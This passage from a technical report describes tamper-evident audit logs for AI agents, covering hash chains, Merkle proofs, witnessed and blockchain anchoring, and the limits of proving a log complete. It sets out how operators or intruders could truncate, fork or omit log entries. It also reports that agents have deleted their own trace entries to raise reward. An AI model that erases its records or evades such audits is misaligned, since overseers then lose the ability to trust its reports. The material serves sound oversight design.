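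Sharif's closing entry, which contains a count of the session's entries and a hash computed from its chain, is weaker because the key stays the same. Whoever holds the key can cut the session short and write a new closing entry with a smaller count. Sharif recommends storing the session's hash in a separate append-only system. Without that, the count will mostly catch accidents. The format also starts a new chain for each session, so deleting a whole session breaks no hash in the others. Bindschaedler and colleagues chain the fingerprints of successive batches of entries to each other, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap unless it was the newest.

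Ma and Tsudik's own remedy is to keep one running tag for the whole log. The logging machine computes a tag for each new entry, folds it into the running tag and erases the individual tag. To remove entry 5 undetected, an intruder would have to take its tag back out of the running tag, which is infeasible without a copy of the individual tag. However, a failed check shows that something is wrong but not where, and checking one entry means checking the whole log. Keeping the individual tags would solve both problems but would let anyone build a valid running tag for a shortened log, so Ma and Tsudik extended the scheme to prevent this.

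Backups are also a weakness. An intruder who has Monday's copy of the log and its running tag can restore the log to its state on Monday. The intruder can also discard everything and start a new log, which can be detected only if someone else knows that the old one existed.

A simpler remedy is a checkpoint, a short fingerprint computed from the whole log up to a given moment. If someone outside the operator's control keeps a checkpoint for 1,000 entries, the operator cannot later present a log of 900 as the full record. The operator can still delete entries written since the last checkpoint without being detected.

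### Merkle trees

Checking a single entry in a hash chain against a checkpoint requires a lot of data, because an auditor who has only the newest hash needs at least one hash for every later entry. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach calculated that proving a randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million events would take an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 MB, while their own design needed about 3 KB.

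That design builds on the Merkle tree, in which software hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats until one hash, the root, is left. The root can serve as the checkpoint. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give exact rules for a tree used in public logs of website certificates. Each entry $e_i$ has a leaf $L_i$, and each pair of neighbouring nodes has a parent:

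$$L_i = H(\texttt{00} \,\|\, e_i) \qquad\qquad \text{parent} = H(\texttt{01} \,\|\, \text{left} \,\|\, \text{right})$$

The prefixes 00 and 01 stop anyone from passing off the two hashes beneath a parent as an entry. A log of eight entries has this tree, where N34 is the parent of leaves 3 and 4, and N14 covers entries 1 to 4:

```
                  root
               /        \
           N14            N58
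          /   \          /   \
       N12     N34    N56     N78
       / \     / \    / \     / \
      L1  L2  L3  L4 L5  L6  L7  L8
```

Suppose an auditor holds the root and the operator produces entry 3. To prove that it belongs to the log, the operator sends an inclusion proof of three hashes: L4, N12 and N58. The auditor then makes four computations:

1. Hash entry 3 to get L3.
2. Combine L3 with L4 to get N34.
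3. Combine N12 with N34 to get N14.
4. Combine N14 with N58 to get the root.

If the result matches the root the auditor already holds, entry 3 is in the log as the operator presented it. The auditor can check this without seeing the other seven entries, which is useful when they concern other clients.

A consistency proof shows that a later version of the log has kept everything in an earlier one. Suppose the auditor recorded the root when the log had six entries and now receives the root for eight. The operator sends N14, N56 and N78. The auditor combines N14 with N56, which must give the old root because a six-entry tree has those two branches. The auditor then combines N56 with N78 to get N58, and N14 with N58 to get the new root. If the operator has edited entry 2 in the meantime, N14 has changed, and no single value for it will produce both roots.

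Doubling the log adds about one hash to a proof. For a million entries, an inclusion proof needs at most 20 hashes, which is 640 bytes with SHA-256, and a consistency proof needs at most 21. For a billion entries, the limits are 30 and 31 hashes.

Merkle trees had long served to authenticate fixed collections of data. Crosby and Wallach's history tree adapts them to a log that keeps growing. Once a branch is full, its hash never changes, so the logging software can reconstruct the root of any earlier version by ignoring later entries. Laurie and colleagues specify essentially the same tree, but handle incomplete branches differently.

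The history tree also allows for a less trustworthy operator. Forward integrity protects a log whose keeper is honest until someone breaks in, whereas Crosby and Wallach assume that the keeper may cheat from the start. That is the right assumption for a company that keeps the log of its own AI system. The price is that auditors have to keep asking for proofs. If an operator knows that nobody will ever check a particular checkpoint, it can falsify the entries that checkpoint covers. (It may also show different logs to different readers, which the readers can discover only by comparing checkpoints.)

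Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors can save work by checking a random selection of checkpoints. This works well against repeated falsification. An auditor who checks 5% of all checkpoints has about a 92% chance of catching an operator that falsified 50 of them, but only a 5% chance if the operator falsified just one. A checkpoint that matters in a dispute therefore needs to be checked individually.

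The tree can also let an auditor check that search results are complete. For example, each parent node can record the largest refund beneath it and include that figure in its hash. An auditor who asks for all refunds above 1,000 dollars then receives the matching entries, plus the hash and maximum refund of each branch that contains none. With these, the auditor can confirm that the results include every matching entry in the log. The operator has to choose the searchable attributes when it creates the log, and the method relies on whoever submits an entry to label it correctly.

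### Fixing the bytes

The JSON records `{"amount":40,"order":1182}` and `{"order":1182,"amount":40}` mean the same thing but have different hashes. If a database reorders the fields, a verifier will wrongly report tampering. Every entry therefore needs one fixed byte form, called its canonical form. Shaw and Sharif both use the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which fixes field order and number format. Bindschaedler and colleagues prefer deterministic CBOR, a binary format, because they think JSON is prone to problems with number formats, field order and Unicode text. However, the JSON scheme already fixes field order. Neither format merges the two ways Unicode can represent "é", so the same name can still produce two hashes.

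The JSON scheme treats numbers as floating-point values, which cannot distinguish 9007199254740992 from 9007199254740993. Someone could change an order number from one to the other without changing the hash, so developers should store long identifiers as text. It also helps to keep the exact bytes that the logging software hashed and verify those, instead of rebuilding them from a database.

### Who holds the key

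In Sharif's format, entries are signed with the agent's private key. An agent with command-line access can forge entries if it can read the file that contains the key. It is safer to keep the key in a separate logging service that the agent can submit entries to but cannot control. A hardware security module, which signs without revealing its key, prevents theft of the key but will still sign a false entry if the logging service submits one.

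MACs create a different problem because anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. An operator could therefore accuse an auditor who holds $A_1$ of fabricating the log. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) avoids this by using public-key cryptography to separate the creation of a log from its verification. The operator can then let others check the log without enabling them to write it.

Who has the signing key matters less once outsiders hold checkpoints. In Crosby and Wallach's design, the untrusted operator signs its own checkpoints. If the operator cannot provide a consistency proof between two of them, its signatures are evidence against it.

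Signing only checkpoints also saves time. Crosby and Wallach's prototype, which signed a checkpoint after every event, logged 1,750 events per second on one processor core and 10,500 when other hardware did the signing. Signatures therefore took about five sixths of the time. Hashing takes little time by comparison. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder added a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, which is negligible for an agent that waits seconds for each reply from its model.

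### Write-once storage

Cryptography can reveal a deletion but cannot prevent it. Schneier and Kelsey note that prevention takes hardware, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout, and mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. The history tree suits write-once disks because the logging software never has to rewrite a finished node.

Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for an internal audit. This is reasonable if the people being audited cannot replace the disk or, with a cloud service, change the setting that prevents deletion. Write-once storage also preserves any false entries written to the log.

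### Encrypting entries and erasing them

Verifiers can check that an entry is unchanged without reading it. Schneier and Kelsey encrypt each entry and compute the chain over the encrypted text. The decryption key for an entry depends on its type as well as on $A_i$, so the trusted machine can let an auditor read payment entries but not medical ones.

Bindschaedler and colleagues keep sensitive content out of the chain. For each event, the chain holds only a small record with the tool's name, the time and a hash of the full content, which is encrypted in a separate store. An auditor who investigates three entries out of a thousand receives three keys and cannot derive the other keys from them. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that this protection fails if a court orders the operator to hand over the key for a whole batch, because that key opens every entry in it.

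A hash of the content alone can reveal that content if it has few possible values. For example, a refund of less than 10,000 dollars has a million possible amounts to the cent, and a laptop can hash them all in about a second and look for a match. Adding a long random value to the content before hashing prevents this, as long as the operator stores the value with the content and not in the chain.

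Erasing personal data changes an entry, and a hash chain is designed to reveal such changes. Sharif's tombstone, the placeholder for an erased entry, therefore stores the original entry's hash in an extra field. Verifiers accept that value in place of a hash of the tombstone, so the chain still verifies, but no hash covers the tombstone's text and the original signature no longer matches. In the teaching case, someone at the firm could replace the 6 March entry with a tombstone that cites a privacy request, and the chain would still pass, although the auditor would see that an entry had been removed. Such misuse would be riskier if each erasure also added a new signed entry to the end of the chain, with a reference to the request and the name of the employee who approved the erasure.

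If the content is outside the chain, the operator can erase it and its random value without changing any hash. Backups and write-once disks may still hold encrypted copies, so the operator also needs to destroy the decryption key. That works only if nobody can regenerate the key. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, the keys for all entries come from one master secret, so deleting a single key doesn't help while the master secret exists. Separate random keys for each entry or each customer would solve this, but the operator would have to store them all.

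The history tree handles routine deletion at the end of a retention period more tidily. The operator can label each branch with the latest date to which it must keep any entry in that branch. After that date, the operator deletes the branch but keeps its hash and date, and can prove that it deleted nothing too early.

### Which changes each construction reveals

The table applies only if the hash function is sound, and it covers only entries that the logging software actually wrote. "Deletion" means removing an older entry, and "truncation" means removing the newest ones.

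| Construction | Editing | Deletion | Reordering | Truncation | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate signatures on unnumbered entries | Yes | No | No | No | The culprit lacks the signing key |
| Unsigned hash chain that only the operator holds | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The culprit does not recompute the later hashes |
| Hash chain with signed entries | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | The culprit never obtains the signing key |
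| Hash chain with evolving keys | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only once a closing entry is due | The intruder arrives after the entry, no old keys survive, and the verifier checks every tag |
| Evolving keys with one running tag | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The intruder arrives after the entry, no old keys or tags survive, and someone else knows that the log exists |
| Hash chain or Merkle tree with outside checkpoints | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A checkpoint covers the entry, and an outsider keeps it and checks the log against it |

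## Anchoring a log so that outsiders can check it

An old checkpoint can be used to detect a rewritten log only if the operator could not have replaced the checkpoint too. If, in September, the firm in the teaching case deletes the 6 March entry and gives the client's auditor a rebuilt log with a new root, every proof will pass. To detect the change, the auditor needs a root that the firm issued before the deletion, such as the one from 7 March.

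Anchoring means storing a log's checkpoints where the operator cannot rewrite them, either with another party or on a public ledger. The operator has to do this routinely because nobody knows in advance which entries will matter.

### How one operator can show two logs

The firm could also keep two logs from the start. It could give an auditor who has already seen the gateway's records a log that contains the 6 March email, and give the client a log that omits it. If the firm maintains both correctly, each reader will keep receiving valid proofs. This is called a split-view attack, or equivocation. In *Think Global, Act Local*, Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020) point out that readers who communicate only with the log's server can never rule out this attack, because the server can keep a separate, valid log for each of them.

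If a firm shows two readers different versions of its log, they can expose the attack by comparing their signed checkpoints. If both checkpoints cover 5,000 entries but their roots differ, the firm has signed two histories. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) notes that in logs of software updates, too, the signatures show who is to blame.

Cryptographers call this kind of comparison gossip. It is simple in principle, but readers need a way to find each other. In 2020, Meiklejohn and colleagues reported that almost nobody had deployed a gossip protocol. *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) proposes that routers collect the checkpoints that pass through them. *Fortress* (2026) explores using links that already exist between users, such as the contact lists of a messaging app. The customers of a firm that runs an AI agent often have no such links,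 so a third party usually has to compare the checkpoints.

### A copy held by the counterparty

The cheapest way to anchor a log is for the firm to email its newest signed checkpoint to the client each evening, and for the client to file it. The client has to trust only that the public key belongs to the firm. A court would also have to believe that nobody stole the key, because a firm faced with an awkward checkpoint may claim that a thief signed it.

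Counterparty copies of checkpoints protect only clients who take part and keep their files. They don't prevent a split view, in which the firm sends different checkpoints to different clients. A client can also deny having received a checkpoint that supports the firm's case, unless the client has to sign for each one. Counterparty copies suit two companies with a long relationship, but they don't help someone who first hears of the firm when its agent harms them.

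### A trusted timestamp

A time-stamping authority is a service that signs a hash together with the current time. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), better known as RFC 3161, sets out the usual procedure. The firm sends only the hash of its checkpoint, so the authority never sees the log. The authority returns a signed token that contains the hash, the time and a serial number. An outsider who trusts the authority's clock and key can conclude that the checkpoint existed by the stated time.

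A timestamp shows that a log existed by a certain date, but not that it was the only log. A firm that rewrites its log in September cannot get a timestamp token dated 7 March for the new version. But if it kept two logs in March, it could have had both stamped then and can now produce whichever one suits it. RFC 3161 forbids the timestamping authority from including the requester's identity in the token and doesn't require it to publish what it has stamped, so an outsider may have no way to discover the other token.

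Timestamps make counterparty copies stronger evidence. If the client gets the firm's signed checkpoint timestamped on the day it arrives, the firm cannot later claim that someone forged it with a key stolen after that date.

### Certificate Transparency

A transparency log is an append-only log that outsiders can read and audit. The best-known ones belong to Certificate Transparency, which addresses a weakness in how browsers recognise websites. A browser accepts a site's certificate if any of the many certificate authorities it trusts has signed it, so one careless or hacked authority can let a criminal impersonate almost any site.

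Under Certificate Transparency, the certificate authority or the site's owner submits each certificate to public logs. A log returns a signed promise to include the certificate, and the site presents that promise when a browser connects. Site owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested. The logs make it hard to use a false certificate in secret, though they don't stop an authority from issuing one.

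Log operators can also cheat. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) considers an operator who promises to add a certificate but never does, and one who shows a certificate only to its intended victims. Readers can detect the broken promise by requesting an inclusion proof, but to detect the split view they must compare checkpoints with each other.

Certificate Transparency works partly because major browsers reject certificates that lack a log operator's promise to include them, which gives certificate authorities a strong reason to log them. Most AI agents face no comparable requirement, so the email of 6 March would have arrived even if nobody had logged it.

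### Witnesses

A witness is an outside party that checks and co-signs a log's checkpoints. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* that readers accept an authority's statement only after a diverse group of witnesses has checked and signed it. The sample checkpoint in *tlog cosignature*, a specification for such signatures, contains only the log's name, number of entries, root hash and two signatures, one from the log and one from a witness.

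The protocol that Meiklejohn and colleagues propose runs as follows:

1. The log sends its new signed checkpoint to every witness.
2. Each witness checks the signature and replies with the newest checkpoint it already holds for that log.
3. The log sends a consistency proof between the two.
4. If the proof is valid, the witness stores the new checkpoint. If not, it can pass the evidence to an auditor.
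5. A reader asks the witnesses for recent checkpoints, which they sign, and accepts one only if enough of them have signed it.

The number of signatures a reader needs depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. Meiklejohn and colleagues show that if up to $F$ of $3F+1$ witnesses are dishonest, a reader needs $2F+1$ signatures. For example, if up to three of ten witnesses may be dishonest, the reader should require seven signatures. Any two checkpoints with seven signatures each must then share at least four signers, at least one of whom is honest. Since honest witnesses sign only checkpoints that are consistent with those they signed earlier, the two checkpoints cannot contradict each other.

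This safety makes the system less reliable. If the three dishonest witnesses refuse to answer, all seven honest ones must be online. A reader who requires all ten signatures is safe even if nine witnesses are dishonest, but a single offline witness can block every new checkpoint. Speed is less of a problem. In simulations by Meiklejohn and colleagues, a checkpoint gained enough acceptances within 0.3 to 3.1 seconds.

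Witnesses must also be independent of the log and of each other. transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a network of 15 witness devices that trusted custodians keep, but one team, TrustFabric, operates and vouches for the network. An outsider who doubts that team has little reason to count 15 signatures as more than one. According to the page, witnesses also never look at a log's contents, so they would co-sign a log full of false entries.

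Sigstore, an open-source project, runs a public transparency log for software signatures called Rekor. It released a redesigned version in October 2025, and *Rekor v2 GA* described witnessing as a feature still to come, so operators who anchor their logs in Rekor should verify that their checkpoints carry witnesses' signatures. Somebody also has to read the log, and Sigstore's *Threat Model* advises users to audit it for consistency and watch for misuse of their own identities.

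### SCITT and private logs

In March 2026, the IETF published SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), a general architecture for transparency logs. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues wrote the document, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (2026), with software suppliers in mind, but the format accepts other signed statements, so an operator could use it for checkpoints.

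The operator signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service. The service verifies the signature, checks the statement against its published admission rules, adds it to its log and returns a receipt. The receipt contains a signed inclusion proof, which an auditor can verify offline. One statement can carry receipts from several services, and the auditor has to trust the key of at least one of those services.

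Birkholz and colleagues require each service to show all its readers the same sequence of statements, but they don't specify how. A service might use trusted hardware or a consensus protocol, for example, so an auditor needs to know how each one prevents split views. Birkholz and colleagues also acknowledge that those who submit statements can lie in them or withhold some. IETF's *SCRAPI* (2026), a companion interface through which programs would submit statements, was still a draft in May.

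Most agent logs are too private to publish entry by entry. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026), an individual proposal to the IETF, proposes that the operator keep the log and send only checkpoints to witnesses. The operator declares the longest interval it will allow between checkpoints, so a late checkpoint is a warning sign. Each witness must confirm that a new checkpoint extends the last one it accepted from the same log, and must treat a mismatch as evidence of tampering.

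An ordinary SCITT service doesn't make that comparison. It would confirm when it received the firm's checkpoint, but it might also register a conflicting checkpoint from the firm's other log. Mih therefore distinguishes a service that confirms only existence and time from a witness that also confirms continuity. A witness that the operator runs itself doesn't count under the proposal.

### Receipts from the service acted upon

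The counterparty can also write the record itself. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that any service an agent calls should sign a receipt for the call, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a witnessed transparency log. For a refund agent, the payment company would sign a receipt for each refund. The operator couldn't forge or alter a receipt without the payment company's key. Creating a receipt took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop, not counting the time to send it to a public log.

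The owner has to trust the service, which could collude with the operator. The owner also depends on the log to return every matching receipt, since a log that returned only ten out of twenty would still pass every cryptographic check. Downloading the whole log would solve this but take more bandwidth, and publishing each receipt in several logs would make suppression harder. The largest obstacle is that services have little reason to produce these receipts, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

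### Public blockchains

A public blockchain is a ledger that many computers copy and extend under common rules, so that they all agree on the same sequence of transactions. To anchor a checkpoint, the operator puts the root hash into a transaction and pays a fee. Ge, Sun and Szalachowski (2019) explain in *Permissionless Blockchains and Secure Logging* that once the transaction is settled, it is practically impossible to change, and everyone sees the same ledger. The outsider has to trust that no group controls enough of the network to rewrite the ledger.

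An operator can still write two checkpoints in unrelated transactions and tell each reader about only one. Catena, a system that Ge and colleagues describe, prevents this on Bitcoin by making each checkpoint's transaction spend a coin that the previous checkpoint's transaction created. Since nobody can spend a coin twice, the operator cannot split the log unless Bitcoin fails. The reader must still know which transaction started the log.

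Blockchain timestamps are approximate. In the comparison by Ge and colleagues, the time on a Bitcoin block could be off by up to two hours, and the time on an Ethereum block by about 15 seconds. Either timestamp is accurate enough to show that a log dated March existed in March, but a two-hour error could matter in a dispute over whether an approval came before an email.

| Anchor | What the outsider must trust | Does it prevent a split view? |
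|---|---|---|
| Copy held by the counterparty | The operator's key and the counterparty's safekeeping | Only if counterparties compare their copies |
| RFC 3161 timestamp | The authority's clock and key | No |
| Checkpoint in a public transparency log | The log's operator, or enough of its witnesses | Only if someone looks for rival checkpoints |
| Witnesses who compare the operator's successive checkpoints | That few enough of them are dishonest | Yes, for readers who require enough signatures |
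| Public blockchain | That nobody can rewrite the chain | Yes, if the reader knows where the log starts and the system allows only one continuation |

### What it takes to verify one entry

To verify the entry of 6 March, the client's auditor needs five things:

- the entry, exactly as the logging software hashed it
- the inclusion proof
- the checkpoint and its anchor, which may be a timestamp token, a set of witnesses' signatures or a blockchain transaction
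- the authentic identity of the log
- the payload, meaning the full content of the action, if the log contains only its hash, together with the decryption key and any random value that went into the hash

The auditor decrypts the payload, hashes it and compares the result with the hash in the entry. Next, the auditor hashes the entry and uses the inclusion proof to compute the root. If the root matches the checkpoint, the auditor checks that the anchor is genuine and belongs to the right log.

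Auditors need to know in advance which log is official, because a firm that kept two could otherwise choose the more flattering one later. A witnessed log is identified by its name and public key, and the auditor also needs the witnesses' keys. A log anchored to a blockchain is identified by the address of the program that stores its checkpoints and the account that submits them. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that the operator publish this information in a signed document. The operator could give different documents to different customers, so writing the log's identity into each customer's contract is safer.

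The proofs and payloads must still be available when a dispute arises. Sigstore advises users to keep the inclusion proof that Rekor returns on upload, and it plans to eventually shut down each Rekor log and replace it with a new one. The anchor contains only a hash, so if the operator loses the payload or refuses to hand it over, nobody can reconstruct it from the hash. Contracts should therefore require the operator to keep payloads for a fixed period and specify who can demand them.

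### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues have built and tested a complete anchored log for AI agents, the Agent Flight Recorder. Their recorder intercepts each tool call and stores eight kinds of information:

- the action that the model proposed
- the policy checks and their results
- any human approval
- the command that ran
- its effects
- the sources and environment behind the action
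- the versions of the code involved
- any delegation from another agent

It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it.

The recorder links the entries in a hash chain and groups them into batches, called epochs, with a Merkle tree for each. If $M_t$ is the root of batch $t$, the value that goes to the blockchain is

$$R_t = H(M_t \,\|\, R_{t-1})$$

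Each anchored value commits to its own batch and all earlier ones. A blockchain program of about 30 lines stores each value with a pointer to the previous one. If the same account submits two values for one batch, the first counts and the second is evidence of misbehaviour.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested five configurations, each adding one layer to the previous one, to find out what each layer contributes. They tampered with a 10,000-entry log at ten positions, including the last two entries. For the "fork" attack, they recorded a second version of the history and compared it with the original's anchors.

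| Configuration | Median time per entry | Bytes per entry | Edits found | Deletions found | Reorderings found | Forks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain JSON log | 20.3 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| + structured fields in CBOR | 6.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| + hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| + Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| + blockchain anchor | 47.6 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

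The hash chain missed tampering at one position in ten, the last, because no later entry covers it. No configuration raised a false alarm. The percentages confirm that the software matches the mathematical predictions for these attacks. They do not estimate how often tampering would succeed in practice, since hash checks give the same result every time.

The test edits and deletions left the later hashes unchanged. An intruder who also recomputed those hashes and the stored roots would evade both the chain and the Merkle trees. Only the anchored configuration would expose the edit, and only in batches that the operator had already anchored. The fork test comes closest to this attack, and detection in that test depended on the anchor.

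Recording an entry takes about 48 microseconds in total, about 27 more than the 20 a plain JSON log takes. Roughly one entry in a hundred takes about 30 milliseconds, because it closes a batch and the recorder has to prepare and sign a transaction. A live system could prepare and sign the transaction in the background.

The structured fields also made the log easier to search. In one simulated incident, a text search of the plain log for policy checks returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant. A search by field returned only the relevant one. Any well-structured log would have this advantage, with or without cryptography.

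Almost all of Bindschaedler and colleagues' test data was synthetic. The real data was 38 events from five runs of a coding agent, which included no approvals or delegations, and they used it only to check the recording time. The only kind of anchor they tested was a blockchain. Their finding that only the blockchain configuration allows neutral verification therefore shows that it beat the same recorder without an anchor, but not how it would compare with a witnessed log or a timestamp. They explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, because an action that bypasses the recorder leaves no entry. As future work, they suggest attested gateways, which prove to outsiders that they are running unmodified code.

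### How long history can still be rewritten

An anchor protects a batch of log entries only after the operator submits it. If a batch holds 100 entries and one arrives each second, the first entry is unprotected for at least 99 seconds. An intruder who gains access just before the batch closes can rewrite nearly all of it undetected. The time available for rewriting is roughly the batch size multiplied by the average time between entries, plus the time the anchor takes to become final.

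Smaller batches shorten this period but require more transactions. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured on a test network how much computation one anchor requires, and projected the fees for 100,000 entries, or about 28 hours of activity at one entry per second. Transactions cost much less on a second-layer chain than on Ethereum's own chain, because the second-layer chain processes them separately and posts the results to Ethereum.

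| Entries per batch | Time to fill a batch | Anchors | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a second-layer chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | 10,000 | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | 1,000 | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | 100 | $689 | $0.23 |

These dollar figures assume that ether, Ethereum's currency, is priced at $2,500 and that the fee rate on the second-layer chain is 3,000 times lower than on Ethereum. If fees were ten times higher, 100,000 entries would cost $23 on the second-layer chain and almost $70,000 on Ethereum.

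Operators should close a batch after a fixed time as well as after a fixed number of entries, because real agents don't work at a steady rate. An office agent that writes 20 entries a day would take five days to fill a batch of 100, and the firm could change the log's contents during that time. Mih's declared interval between checkpoints sets such a time limit, and Mih gives the resulting window for backdating as that interval plus the witness's delay.

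An operator can also delay an anchor to gain time to alter the latest batch. The blockchain does not flag late anchors, so someone has to watch for them. Mih's proposal gives this task to the witnesses, whereas the Agent Flight Recorder needs a separate watcher.

### The dispute over blockchains

The main argument for a public blockchain is that the parties don't have to agree on an intermediary in advance. Suppose one company's agent delegates a task to another company's agent and the result harms someone. The two companies may never have discussed whose timestamp or transparency log they would accept. Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that a public chain still gives them a neutral place to anchor the log, and that the anchor survives even if the operator goes out of business.

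Zhou (2024), in *Witnessing Sigstore’s transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain*, adds that a government could compel several witnesses to co-sign a false checkpoint, and that an attacker who controls a reader's network could hide the honest ones. The first objection is stronger, because if a reader requires a fixed number of signatures, hiding witnesses prevents verification but doesn't make a false checkpoint pass. Zhou prefers Ethereum because more than a million validators secured it in August 2024. However, one organisation can run many validators, so the number of independent parties is smaller.

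In *sigstore, blockchain vs transparency logs*, Hinds and Torres-Arias explain why Sigstore chose a transparency log over a blockchain. Blockchains charge fees, require users to protect a private key and are vulnerable to a group gaining majority control. Hinds and Torres-Arias accept that decentralisation is an advantage in principle, but observe that many applications reach Ethereum through a few central companies. They also recall that Ethereum's developers created a new version of the chain after the hack of a fund called the DAO, which suggests that a small group could override the rules.

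Some of these objections matter less for an AI operator than for Sigstore, whose users include unpaid volunteers. A company that already guards signing keys can guard one more, and it can easily afford $2.30. Delay is rarely a deciding factor either, since Rekor also takes a few seconds to accept an entry. Availability is more serious, because if the chain is unreachable, the agent keeps acting without anchors and a longer stretch of the log stays open to rewriting. Many second-layer chains depend on a single company to order their transactions, although users can often bypass it by writing to Ethereum directly.

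A blockchain doesn't entirely remove the need for prior agreement. Both sides must still know which account belongs to the operator, and someone must be able to obtain the payload. An operator can also register its checkpoints with several transparency services at once, as SCITT permits, so a stranger needs to accept only one of them afterwards. A blockchain therefore has an advantage only in disputes where the parties would accept none of the available services.

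Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that a transparency log or a timestamp may be cheaper and simpler where two parties have agreed on an auditor. A firm that answers mainly to known customers and one regulator should probably start with witnesses. If its agents deal with strangers, also anchoring the log on a cheap chain is worth the few dollars it costs. The two methods can be combined. Zhou wrote software that submits Rekor's checkpoints to a second-layer chain, so that readers can check the log without relying on any witness.

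### What the client can prove in September

Suppose the firm had sent a checkpoint to independent witnesses every ten minutes since January. The client's auditor could then establish that the entry of 6 March was recorded within about ten minutes of the time its position in the log implies, that nobody has changed it since, and that the firm has not removed any entries around it. The auditor could also rule out that the firm showed different versions of the log to readers who rely on the same witnesses. The firm would benefit too. If the log contained an approval that helped its case, the client could not claim that the firm invented it after the complaint.

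The auditor still couldn't tell whether Alvarez clicked the button. Mih acknowledges that witnessed checkpoints also cannot rule out that the firm has another log under a different name. If the harness sent a second email to the press without logging it, every checkpoint would still verify. Zhao and colleagues prove that the audited party's own records cannot establish completeness, and anchoring only makes later changes to those records detectable.

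## Why a log that verifies can still be incomplete

If a harness pays a refund and never writes an entry for it, the next entry will contain the hash of the last entry written, so the chain has no gap. The signatures, Merkle proofs and outside checkpoints will also be correct, because they are computed from the entries the harness wrote. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) notes that ordinary logging software loses records by accident, and that agents have deleted their own trace entries, sometimes unprompted when doing so raised their reward.

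Zhao and colleagues prove that no check of the log itself can make up for such an omission. Their proof concerns specific claims about an agent, so it first sets out what a claim must specify to be checkable.

### The four elements of a checkable claim

A claim must specify a policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. Zhao and colleagues adapted this list from ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard that requires practitioners to ask, before they accept a job, whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can obtain the evidence.

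The firm in the teaching case states that a person approves every external email. Rewriting that statement as a checkable claim changes it considerably.

| Element | Public statement | Checkable claim |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and version | None | P-7, version 3: a signed-in person must approve a permission before sending, and it must name the recipient and the attachment's hash |
| Actions and period | Every external email, at any time | Emails with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm, 1 to 31 March 2026 |
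| Records and writers | None | The logs of the agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway |
| Decision rule | None | The gateway's log, if complete, supplies the list of emails, and the server's log should hold a permission for each |

P-7 lets one permission cover several documents for the same recipient, so a person can approve a batch at once. Someone who reads only the public statement would probably assume that a person looks at each email. The claim "Our agent is safe" has none of the four elements, so an auditor can't check it.

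### Three verdicts

Zhao and colleagues allow three verdicts on a claim that every action met a policy:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that an authenticated action within the scope broke the policy. If the violation consists of something missing, such as a permission, the record that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope, and each action complied.
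- **Undecidable:** neither of these applies. The auditor then names the missing record.

For example, an auditor who sees only the agent's settings has to answer "undecidable". The settings let the agent email any domain and include an approval step. They show what the agent could do in March, but not what it did. If the firm has lost a record, the auditor reports the loss as a separate finding, because a permission missing from the surviving records may still have existed.

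### Two histories with the same log

The proof uses a simple model of an audit. The audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. It writes its own records and may sign them. It may omit actions but never records one it didn't take. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record everything that passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter or forge their records. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

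The argument then takes five steps:

1. In one possible March, the agent sends emails A and B, and a person approved both. The claim is true, and the agent's log contains A and B.
2. In another possible March, the agent also sends email C, which nobody approved. The claim is false, but the harness leaves C out, so the log again contains only A and B.
3. The entries are identical in both histories, and so are their hashes, their signatures and any checkpoints that outsiders hold.
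4. A rule that reads only these records must return the same verdict for both histories.
5. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so a sound rule can only return "undecidable".

Whenever a claim is true, there is another possible history in which the audited party committed one more violation and left it out. Zhao and colleagues draw three corollaries about when a sound rule can never return "supported":

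- **Coverage:** a violation could have happened without changing any independent record the rule reads.
- **Authorization:** the independent records don't show that a person approved each action with the arguments that determine its effect. A click that only the agent's chat window recorded is not enough, because the records could look the same if nobody had clicked.
- **Integrity:** the rule relies on signatures, hash chains or outside checkpoints of the audited party's own entries. An omitted action changes none of these.

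A false log can pass verification in practice too. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a harness write a false record in 28 runs, and the hash chain verified in every one.

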